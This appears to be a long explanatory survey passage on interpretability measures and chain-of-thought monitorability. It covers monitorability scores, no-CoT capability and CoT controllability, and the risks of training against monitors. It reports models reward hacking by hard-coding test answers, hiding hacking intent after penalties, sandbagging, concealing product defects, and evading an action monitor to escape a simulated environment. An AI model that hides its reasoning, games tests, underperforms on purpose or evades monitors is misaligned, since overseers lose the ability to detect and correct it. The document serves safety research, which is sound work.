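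They also showed 20 people pictures of ten attributes from the sketches, each with a written description. People agreed with 77.5% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.7% of deliberately wrong ones. This suggests that people can usually recognise the attributes when given a description, but the test didn't measure whether they could name them unaided.

ExpO's fidelity score measures how well a linear model predicts the effect of small changes to the input. The self-explaining network adds a check for the worst case. FLINT's score covers the whole range of test images and comes with a count of the attributes a person has to consider, but it doesn't measure the effect of small changes to an image.

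### Perfect scores without understanding

A network that gives the same output for every input gets perfect scores for fidelity and stability. A flat line fits it exactly, the explanation never changes, and an interpreter like FLINT's could always match its output. The prediction loss rules out this extreme, but a penalty based on these measures can still favor flatter functions.

The version of ExpO for images directly penalises any change in the network's output near a training image. It was tested on handwritten digits using saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the predicted class. ExpO reduced the maps' instability score from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. Because the score is squared, making the original maps 93 times fainter would have reduced it by the same amount. The new maps did follow the pen strokes more clearly, but the score doesn't measure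 how much they improved in this way.

The fidelity penalty is less crude because it discourages only the behaviour that a linear model can't capture. Plumb and colleagues point out that a steep straight line changes a lot but is easy to explain. A smoother or straighter network can still be right for bad reasons. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and the predicted risk rises linearly with the strength of the mark. Its fidelity and stability scores would be perfect. An accurate explanation can expose this kind of mistake, as when a self-explaining network classified a deer as a ship and its explanation pointed to the blue background. But someone has to read the explanation, because the scores don't measure whether the network's reasons are good.

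An accurate explanation may also reveal very little about the mechanism. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found linear formulas that reproduce the final internal state of language models with up to 70 billion parameters almost exactly. The method freezes the nonlinear parts of the calculation at their values for one prompt. Applied to x × x at x = 2, it would freeze one x and leave 2x, which gives the correct answer of 4 at x = 2 but 6 instead of 9 at x = 3. Each of Golden's formulas similarly fails for inputs other than its own prompt, even very similar ones. Plumb and colleagues measure error both at the input and across its neighbourhood, and only the second measure would detect this failure. Even a formula that worked across the neighbourhood wouldn't show which circuits produced the output, since two networks can compute the same function in different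 ways.

### Have these penalties reached large language models?

Nobody appears to have trained a large language model with ExpO's own penalty. If a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a 1,000-token prompt contains about 4 million numbers, far too many for a method whose computation grows with the cube of that count. Words also can't change by small amounts the way a house's age can.

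Researchers have also trained other transformers with related penalties. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained image models to rely on the same evidence when an image is geometrically transformed. Stability, where higher is better, rose from 0.14 to 0.27 in one model and from 0.15 to 0.23 in a larger one, while accuracy fell slightly. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) trained small language models to attend to the words that justify an answer. Average performance improved on only 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model.

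Madsen and colleagues measure how much a word matters by replacing it with a mask and recording how much the output's score changes. In an ordinary model, the change may partly reflect the unfamiliarity of the masked input. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked text, so masks are familiar input. The test can still miss the effects of words in combination. If either of two words is enough to produce an answer, masking them one at a time makes both look irrelevant.

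The closest equivalent to ExpO for large language models replaces the linear formula with a written explanation, and the squared error with another model's success at predicting behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe which requests it would refuse, then tested whether the description helped another model to predict its refusals:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

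If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the gain is 0.75. Training the model to write better descriptions raised the gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Training it to follow its descriptions, which is closer to what ExpO does, made the model safer but left the gain at −0.29. The constant function has a counterpart in this method, because a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. Models also drifted towards vague rules such as "be safe". Pres and colleagues had to add rewards and other restrictions to prevent this.

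Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied a similar reward to the written reasoning of models with up to 235 billion parameters. The reward greatly improved predictions of how answers would change when the researchers removed a hint from the prompt, but improved predictions for more varied changes to the prompt by only about 2 percentage points. As with ExpO's neighbourhoods, the meaning of a good score depends on the choice of altered inputs.

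Other results are less encouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that training on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain unusual behaviour and mistakes, then gave the explanations to five other models that tried to predict what the trained models would do. This helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

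## Whether the written reasoning can be read

A model can describe itself wrongly without the rest of its behaviour changing, but its chain of thought is more closely tied to what it does because each token it writes becomes input to the tokens that follow. People can therefore read part of the computation, and researchers have developed several scores for how much they can learn from the text.

### Text that is readable, complete or revealing

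Suppose a coding model has to repair a function that adds up the first n square numbers. The tests try only n = 4 and n = 7, where the right answers are 30 and 140. The model cheats by writing code that returns those two numbers. It might have written any of these lines first:

| Written reasoning | Easy to read? | Enough to reproduce the code? | Reveals the cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The function has a loop and a running total. I'll tidy it and check the result." | Yes | No | No |
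| "Return 30 for 4, return 140 for 7, otherwise return 0." | Yes | Yes | Only to someone who knows which inputs the tests use |
| "real fix hard. tests 2 vals, hardcode" | Barely | No | Yes |

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score the first two properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same final output. A language model assigns both scores from a fixed prompt, so a builder can score any reasoning a model has already written. Emmons and colleagues checked the scores on reasoning they had deliberately degraded, then applied them to several leading models on hard benchmarks. The models scored highly on both measures.

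These scores are easy to produce, but the judge is a language model, which may follow notes that most people would find unreadable. If the judge can solve the problem unaided, it may also fail to flag a missing step. Neither score covers the last column of the table. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of how readable reasoning is by default, to use alongside tests of models that have an incentive to be evasive.

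### Monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict chosen properties of a model's behaviour. The property may be a form of misbehaviour, such as deception, or something harmless, such as whether the model used a hint. A better monitor can raise the monitorability score even if the reasoning stays the same.

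*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the same research, explains that monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing from the text or because the monitor can't understand it. Guan and colleagues don't require the text to record the whole computation, a standard they consider too strict and difficult or impossible to measure. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that also knows this can still follow the work.

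The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "monitorability" more broadly. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. By this definition, a model with unreadable reasoning could still be monitorable if its actions revealed enough about what it was doing.

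OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations, which cover 24 task environments and fall into three types:

- **Intervention tests** change one thing about the task, for instance by adding a hint. If the change affects the model's behaviour, the monitor should find evidence of it in the reasoning.
- **Process tests** use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
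- **Outcome-property tests** use a property of the output that researchers can check reliably, such as whether code games its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the reasoning.

The combined score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of positive cases that the monitor flags × share of negative cases that it leaves alone

Suppose a model used a hint in 100 runs and ignored it in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the first group and wrongly flags 10 of the second, its g-mean² is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. Accuracy is a worse guide for rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 5 runs out of 100, a monitor that never flags anything is 95% accurate, but its g-mean² is zero.

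Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint. If it gives that answer 30% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, the hint accounts for only 50 of those 80 percentage points, or 62.5% of the hinted answers. The score takes this ratio into account.

### What raised and lowered the score

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the model's reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Letting the monitor itself reason for longer helped more when it could read the model's reasoning.

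Asking the model a follow-up question about the property being monitored improved monitoring further, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before its reply. The replies alone helped less, apparently because they disclosed less to the user. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

To study how model size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over two orders of magnitude, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could come close to the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized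 one did not fit the trend, so the exact relationship between size and ease of monitoring is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning had little effect on monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed about the same. Two runs from one company can't establish a general rule, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that such early gains depend on the training data and don't always occur.

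Monitoring models without reading their reasoning may be getting harder. AISI had models try to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The model refused to try in 64% of all its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Even so, a builder who loses readable reasoning can't assume that monitoring actions will make up for the loss.

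### A fall in the score that was only noise

One of OpenAI's tests measures sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The score on this test seemed to drop late in a large reinforcement learning run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, rather than begun to hide it, so the test had very little left to detect.

The error came from how they chose which problems to count. They ran the model on each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and kept every problem where the target behaviour was more common with it. If an intervention has no effect, chance will still make its estimated effect positive in about half of the problems. The monitor then gets a low score for not finding evidence of an effect that did not occur.

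Raising the threshold doesn't fully solve this, because the problems that pass are disproportionately those where luck exaggerated the effect. The new method therefore uses 18 of each 30 runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to calculate the score. To qualify, the effect must be more than 1.96 times its standard error. For example, if the behaviour occurs in 4 of 18 runs without the intervention, it must occur in at least 10 of 18 with it.

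With this correction, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards. Guan and colleagues consider a score based on so few problems too unreliable to report, so the apparent decline disappeared. A builder who compares checkpoints should therefore track how often the behaviour occurs as well as how often the monitor finds it.

### No-CoT capability

Full monitorability tests need a model that has learned to reason in text and situations where it does what the monitor should detect. Measuring no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning, requires neither. If a model can't solve a type of problem this way, it probably has to write down at least some of its working.

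Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this capability as a time horizon, the typical time a person needs for tasks that the model solves half the time. Researchers plot the model's success rate against the time people need, fit an S-shaped curve and find where it crosses 50%. If a model solved 80% of one-minute tasks and 20% of nine-minute tasks, a symmetrical curve on a logarithmic time scale would cross 50% at three minutes.

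The result for GPT-5.5 across 43 benchmarks from different fields is also roughly three minutes. This time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. Redwood Research treats it as a lower bound on how much hidden reasoning a model could do, since other tasks or better prompting might bring out more. It complements opaque serial depth, which is an upper bound on the number of dependent steps a design allows between readable tokens.

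In AISI's tests of mathematics done without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, while no model tested before it had exceeded about 6. These times are estimates of how long strong competition students would take, so they aren't comparable with Redwood Research's three-minute figure. But at one doubling a year, a rise from 6 to 40 minutes would take nearly three years.

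The strongest models are the hardest to measure because they can solve almost every task in the set. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* had too few long tasks to show where the model starts to fail, so its calculation assumed a score of 0% on benchmarks with very long tasks. One reader objected that the fitted curve did not predict that score and that the assumption changed the estimate. The reply was that the curve is not very informative when a model has solved nearly everything, and that Astra did badly on some shorter puzzles, such as sudoku. The objection and the reply are both reasonable, and the estimate will depend on a guess until someone tests the model on longer tasks.

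### CoT controllability

A model that writes out its reasoning might still be able to leave out the parts that matter. CoT controllability is how well a model can shape its written reasoning to order, and a low score is better for monitoring. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, measured it with a set of tests called CoT-Control. Each test combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word:

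controllability = reasoning texts that follow the instruction ÷ all reasoning texts tested

A model might be told to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this only 5% of the time. Models followed instructions about their final answers more often.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reports results for 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They had usually understood the instruction, because they often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it but kept breaking it.

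Larger open models scored somewhat higher, though the effect of size tapered off. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search found prompts that raised controllability, but the gains mostly did not carry over to new types of instruction.

Longer reasoning lowered the score, partly because it gives a model more chances to break the instruction. A model that breaks an instruction once every 1,000 words on average has about a 61% chance of writing 500 words without a slip and less than a 1% chance of writing 5,000 without one. The lower score is still good news for monitoring, because a model hiding something would also have to avoid every slip. But it doesn't show that the model has less control over each sentence.

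The same caution may apply to reinforcement learning. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, controllability fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. If the training also lengthened the model's reasoning, as it often does, the extra length could explain some of the fall. Chen and colleagues offered two hypotheses for why newer Claude models scored lower than older ones. One was that the newer models had more reinforcement learning, and the other was that developers might have trained the reasoning of some older models directly.

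Newer models fall outside the reassuring range from March. According to the news site Forkast, controllability was 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. AISI likewise found recent models better at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

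### OpenAI's study of the whole lifecycle

Both proxies had now risen in the newest models, but a comparison of released models can't show which part of development was responsible. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked at the parts separately. Their study, which OpenAI published on November 10, covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of text written by models as training data:

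| Part of development | What made a difference | Proxy that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity in the base model | No-CoT capability |
| Architecture | Some changes of design | No-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Training with it | CoT controllability, in some cases |
| Model-generated data | Training on it | CoT controllability, in some cases |

A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. Lower perplexity means it predicts text better. Architecture has the effect one would expect from opaque serial depth, since a design that allows more steps between tokens gives the model more room to reason before it writes anything.

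The finding on reinforcement learning is compatible with the March result, even though it looks like a reversal. OLMo-3-7B is a small model, and its training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Training on a wider range of tasks may also reward models for following detailed instructions, and that skill could carry over to their reasoning. The finding is also compatible with the two large runs in which monitorability stayed about level, because a model can become better at controlling its reasoning without using that ability.

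Model-generated data may work in a similar way. If the training text includes reasoning that other models wrote to a set style, the new model could learn to shape its own reasoning as it would any other writing. This mechanism is a guess, but it matters to builders because they might be able to filter out such data, while giving up reinforcement learning would be much harder.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale towards more intelligent systems. They forecast this from the two proxies, both of which they call imperfect, rather than from a measured fall in monitorability across the four parts of the study. The forecast is still notable coming from OpenAI, which describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

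The forecast is plausible because the proxies cover two ways for monitoring to fail. A model with more no-CoT capability has less need to write its reasoning down, and greater controllability lets it control more of what it does write. A builder who held one steady could still lose monitorability if the other increased.

AISI has independently gathered similar evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases this finding on the institute's own testing of models before release.

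### Perplexity as an early warning

In the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with no-CoT capability, which is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. After fine-tuning, models whose base versions had lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning. If perplexity predicts no-CoT capability, a builder could get a warning during pretraining, long before the model has any written reasoning to score.

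Perplexity comes straight from the usual pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, the average loss is about 2.08 and the perplexity is 8.

The link has a plausible explanation. People leave out most of their reasoning when they write, so pretraining rewards a model for working out the missing steps internally. For example, if a training text contains the sentence "17 boxes of 23 apples make 391 apples", a model that hasn't memorized the answer can predict "391" reliably only by doing the multiplication within a single pass. A model that predicts text better has probably become better at working out such missing steps.

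A correlation across models doesn't show how much of the effect is due to perplexity itself. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, with more training compute, and any of these could raise no-CoT capability. Perplexities are comparable only if the models predict the same text, divided into the same tokens. draganover argues that looping a model's layers can add further no-CoT capability, so two base models with equal perplexity may still differ in what they can do without written reasoning.

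draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish how its base models' perplexities relate to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. That would help outsiders to separate these explanations. It would not give builders an easy remedy, because lowering the loss is the whole aim of pretraining. A developer who kept perplexity high to protect monitorability would be choosing a worse base model.

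### Silent ability and silent behaviour

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons why a model's reasoning may appear in its text. The task may be too hard to do without writing the reasoning out, or the model may tend to think aloud even when it doesn't have to. No-CoT capability measures only how far the first reason has weakened. A model with a 40-minute horizon may still write out everything a monitor needs, but the monitor would be relying on a tendency that further training could change.

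The tasks may also be unrepresentative. Most problems with a known human solution time have short, checkable answers. A model that can solve a competition problem without writing out its reasoning may not be able to plan a long deception that way, and the reverse could also be true.

Tests of controllability have a similar gap. An ideal test would use models that already have harmful goals and check whether they can keep those goals out of their reasoning. CoT-Control instead measures whether models follow a user's explicit instructions, which often concern harmless features such as capital letters. OpenAI accepts that this could overestimate or underestimate models' ability to hide harmful goals. AISI's tests also used explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. A higher score might reflect better instruction-following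 more than any tendency to conceal.

OpenAI describes controllability as an early warning. This is a reasonable use because a rise in controllability gives a builder a reason to run fuller tests. A low score is weaker evidence, since reasoning can become uninformative even if the model cannot control it.

Monitorability tests are more direct, but each covers a single property, and an average across them can hide a bad result. OpenAI's models did well overall but scored very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell when a model is giving in to a user's opinion. The tests also can't reveal failures in behaviours they don't include.

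Better-behaved models misbehave too rarely in tests for anyone to measure whether a monitor reading their reasoning would notice. Researchers can still test the monitor on ordinary tasks, such as identifying which theorem a model used, but it is an open question how well those results predict whether it would catch serious misbehaviour.

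## What happens when a network is trained on the measure

Developers can train a network to score well on an interpretability measure. Tree regularization does this for simplicity, and ExpO does it for fidelity. Developers can also train against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, by lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor reports misbehaviour. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that they should never do this, and should train only on the final output, not on the method that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that method.

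### The argument against it

The argument has four premises, and they don't hold equally for every measure:

| Premise | Forcing most weights to zero | Penalising what a monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is only a proxy for understanding | True | True |
| Training can improve the score without making the change the builder wanted | False for the zeros, because the program really does remove those connections | True, because a model can change its words and keep its behaviour |
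| The network may end up no easier to understand | True, because complexity can move elsewhere | True |
| The builder loses the instrument that would have shown this | Mostly false, because other tests still work | True, unless the builder has another way to check |

With softmax linear units, for example, complexity moved elsewhere, because a rescaling step allowed some concepts to stay spread over many neurons. If a builder forces weights to zero, the share of zeros is no longer evidence of anything. But Gao and colleagues could still measure circuit sizes and predict which lists would confuse the model, because training had not optimized for either. A concept bottleneck is an intermediate case because labels constrain its units but don't prevent leakage.

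Training on an interpretability measure is worse than training on other imperfect proxies because developers lose the means of seeing what went wrong. Anyone can see when a model has learned to write long answers because raters prefer them, but if it learns to avoid triggering a monitor, the readings are the same as if the misbehaviour had stopped. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a 2022 passage in which Yudkowsky made this point. Penalising detected bad thoughts, he argued, produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect, so "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

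### Evidence from reasoning models

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported an early test. A language model that read another model's reasoning could detect reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Penalising the "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and the models hid their intent.

Google later found the same pattern by accident, in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while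 hacking-associated features of its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, had become about 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. A builder who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking was declining.

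In a comparable run after Google had fixed the mistake, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout training. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it covers only two runs. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the additional hacking, which reinforcement learning can produce without a penalty on the reasoning.

OpenAI made a similar mistake while training models it later released, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Some of the language models that graded attempts at tasks were given the reasoning as well as the result. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered this by running a new automatic detector on past training. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6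 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score. Redwood Research mostly agrees, and its reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised.

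The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 of every million attempts (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

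The comparison of graders can't rule this out. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ, which would hide an effect of 1%. A small effect can still add up over a long training run. Redwood's reviewer roughly assumes that the effect is proportional to the reasoning's share of the spread in rewards. If that share is a ten-thousandth, ten million attempts would change the reasoning about as much as 1,000 attempts graded on the reasoning alone. In OpenAI's experiments, similar or greater pressure did not change several properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The reviewer finds these experiments convincing for the properties tested, but expects others to change at different speeds.

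### Pressure that arrives indirectly

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative even when the grader sees only the model's outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to reason in the same style. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each.

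Another possible cause is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which developers often add to keep training stable. Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked them not to use these, but the models learned to use them anyway. The model trained with the penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the one trained without it described its hacking faithfully. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

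*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause. Redwood's reviewer also worries about developers who train new models on text from older ones, because the new models may inherit reasoning that earlier training had damaged. The reviewer thinks these indirect effects could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

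### The case for studying it anyway

Some interpretability researchers think the ban is too broad, at least for research. All training, including training on behaviour, optimises some proxy for what developers want, so these researchers see no reason in principle to treat a model's internals differently. Internals might also make some goals easier to specify. For example, developers may want a model to behave well for the right reasons and not just because it has recognised a test, but its outputs could be identical in both cases.

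These researchers also argue that a measure doesn't always have to be impossible to fool. Gradient descent tends to find the solution that is easiest to learn. If a network could learn a task in two ways, one of them unwanted, a penalty on the unwanted way is enough if evading it is harder than learning the task the other way. But if hacking still earns more reward and a monitor penalises any mention of it, the easiest solution may be to hack without mentioning it.

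The outcome also seems to depend on how the training is set up. In work on monitors that read activations, cited in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues found that the results depend on the strength of the detector, the limits on how far the model can change, and the pressure to evade detection.

Byrnes accepts the argument against using the technique on language models, calling the straightforward version "almost definitely a very bad idea", but defends a version modelled on the human brain. People can feel distress merely because they believe a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes takes this to mean that something in the brain reads beliefs and turns them into reward. The reward changes what the person wants, while the brain updates beliefs separately, by how well they predict events. Training therefore does not directly push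 the beliefs to become harder to read.

A later correction weakens this defence. If a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm already exists, and the system happens to try it, the reward makes it more likely to recur. The separation only stops the reward from directly creating such a plan. Language models have no such separation, because the same weights store what they predict and what they tend to do. One reader suggested applying the interpretability reward's updates only to selected weights, but nobody knows whether a competitive model could have weights that store only what it tends to do.

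### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do train on the reasoning, but without a monitor. They reward reasoning that makes the model's own output more predictable. For each prompt, the model writes several reasoning texts, each followed by an output. The program then calculates how likely each output would have been after each of the texts:

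reward = [log P(output, given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output) over all the reasoning texts)] ÷ number of tokens in the output

All the probabilities are also conditioned on the prompt. Suppose there are four texts, and the first led to the one-token answer "B". The model gives "B" a probability of 0.8 after the first text and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If "B" had a probability of 0.8 after all four texts, the reward would be zero, because the first text would add nothing to the information already in the prompt.

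Averaged over many samples, this reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The reward would be low for a vague promise to tidy up some code, because either an honest solution or a cheat could follow it. It would be much higher for "Return 30 for 4, return 140 for 7" if the code did exactly that.

A model could also earn the reward with a private code. It might, for instance, begin its reasoning with "Hmm" whenever it was about to cheat, which would predict the output but mean nothing to a reader. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the output probabilities after any given text can move from those of the starting model. They measure this movement by chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability. If "Hmm" didn't lead to cheating in the starting model,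 training it to do so would count toward the limit. The limit wouldn't remove a code that the starting model already had.

They also cap the reward within each group of texts at the 75th percentile. Making the most informative texts more informative doesn't increase their reward, so training concentrates on the rest.

They tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded:

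| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for short reasoning | Combined legibility and coverage, out of 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Training to evade a monitor | Attempts that hacked the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| | Hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Training on documents about a monitor | Product defects the model denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | False denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

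The first model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 3.79 on science questions before Anwar and colleagues trained it to be brief. The method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%, which falls short of the claim in the paper's summary that it "recovers most or all" of the loss. Rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well for this model, but not for the other two.

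The second model, a small coding model, improved the most in absolute terms. Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, and correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When a version was trained without the limit on output probabilities, the monitor caught 54.5% of its hacks, but false alarms rose to 20.1% and only 20.7% of solutions were correct. By the g-mean² formula, that version would score about 0.44, higher than the 0.36 for the version with the limit, even though it produced fewer correct solutions.

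The third model, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, was trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor and a threat of shutdown. None of them contained an example of disguised reasoning, but the model's reasoning became harder to monitor.

Training on the measure can reveal what a model was already doing, or it can switch the model to different reasoning and behaviour. These results combine both effects. In the coding model, most of the gain in correct solutions came from a switch to reasoning that already led to correct code. A builder who uses this objective should therefore expect it to change the model's behaviour.

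The objective is still a proxy because it rewards information that the model can use, which a person might not be able to understand. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a deliberate attempt at evasion. But the method does not reward avoiding a particular monitor, which would be the most obvious incentive for a model to hide information.

### Four uses of a measure

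The danger depends on how strongly a measure influences the finished network:

| Use | Influence on the network | Value of the score as evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Observing only | None, unless the builder changes the training in response | Unchanged |
| Choosing among finished runs | Determines which network the builder keeps | Somewhat inflated |
| Constraining the architecture | Fixes a property before training | None for that property, but other measures keep their value |
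| Adding a term to the loss | Changes the weights at every step | Low, unless an independent measure agrees |

Suppose a score is the sum of how clear a network really is and some unearned points from a flaw in the measure. A builder has four finished runs:

| Run | Real clarity | Unearned points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| B | 55 | 1 | 56 |
| C | 61 | 3 | 64 |
| D | 58 | 5 | 63 |

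The builder sees only the scores and chooses C, which happens to be the clearest. With other numbers the builder could choose wrongly, but could never select a network with more than the 5 unearned points that arose by chance.

Suppose the builder instead adds the score to the loss and trains A for another 1,000 steps. For the same drop in accuracy, each step could add 0.01 points of clarity or 0.04 unearned points. Gradient descent follows the steeper direction, so A ends with a score of 94 and a clarity of 50. Judged by the score, A looks far better than C, but it is harder to understand.

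Choosing one run out of four also conveys at most two bits of information about the measure, while gradient descent adjusts every weight thousands of times. This difference shrinks as the number of choices grows. An automated search over thousands of designs, or repeated rounds of keeping the best checkpoint and training it further, can find a loophole in the measure without gradients. Even a single choice can go badly if the measure favours the wrong thing. The machine interpretability score, for example, favours early checkpoints.

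### Keeping a second measure out of training

A builder who trains on one measure can keep another solely for checking the result. In the example, testing whether people could predict the network's behaviour would show that A's score of 94 was misleading, unless the test had the same flaw as the measure used in training.

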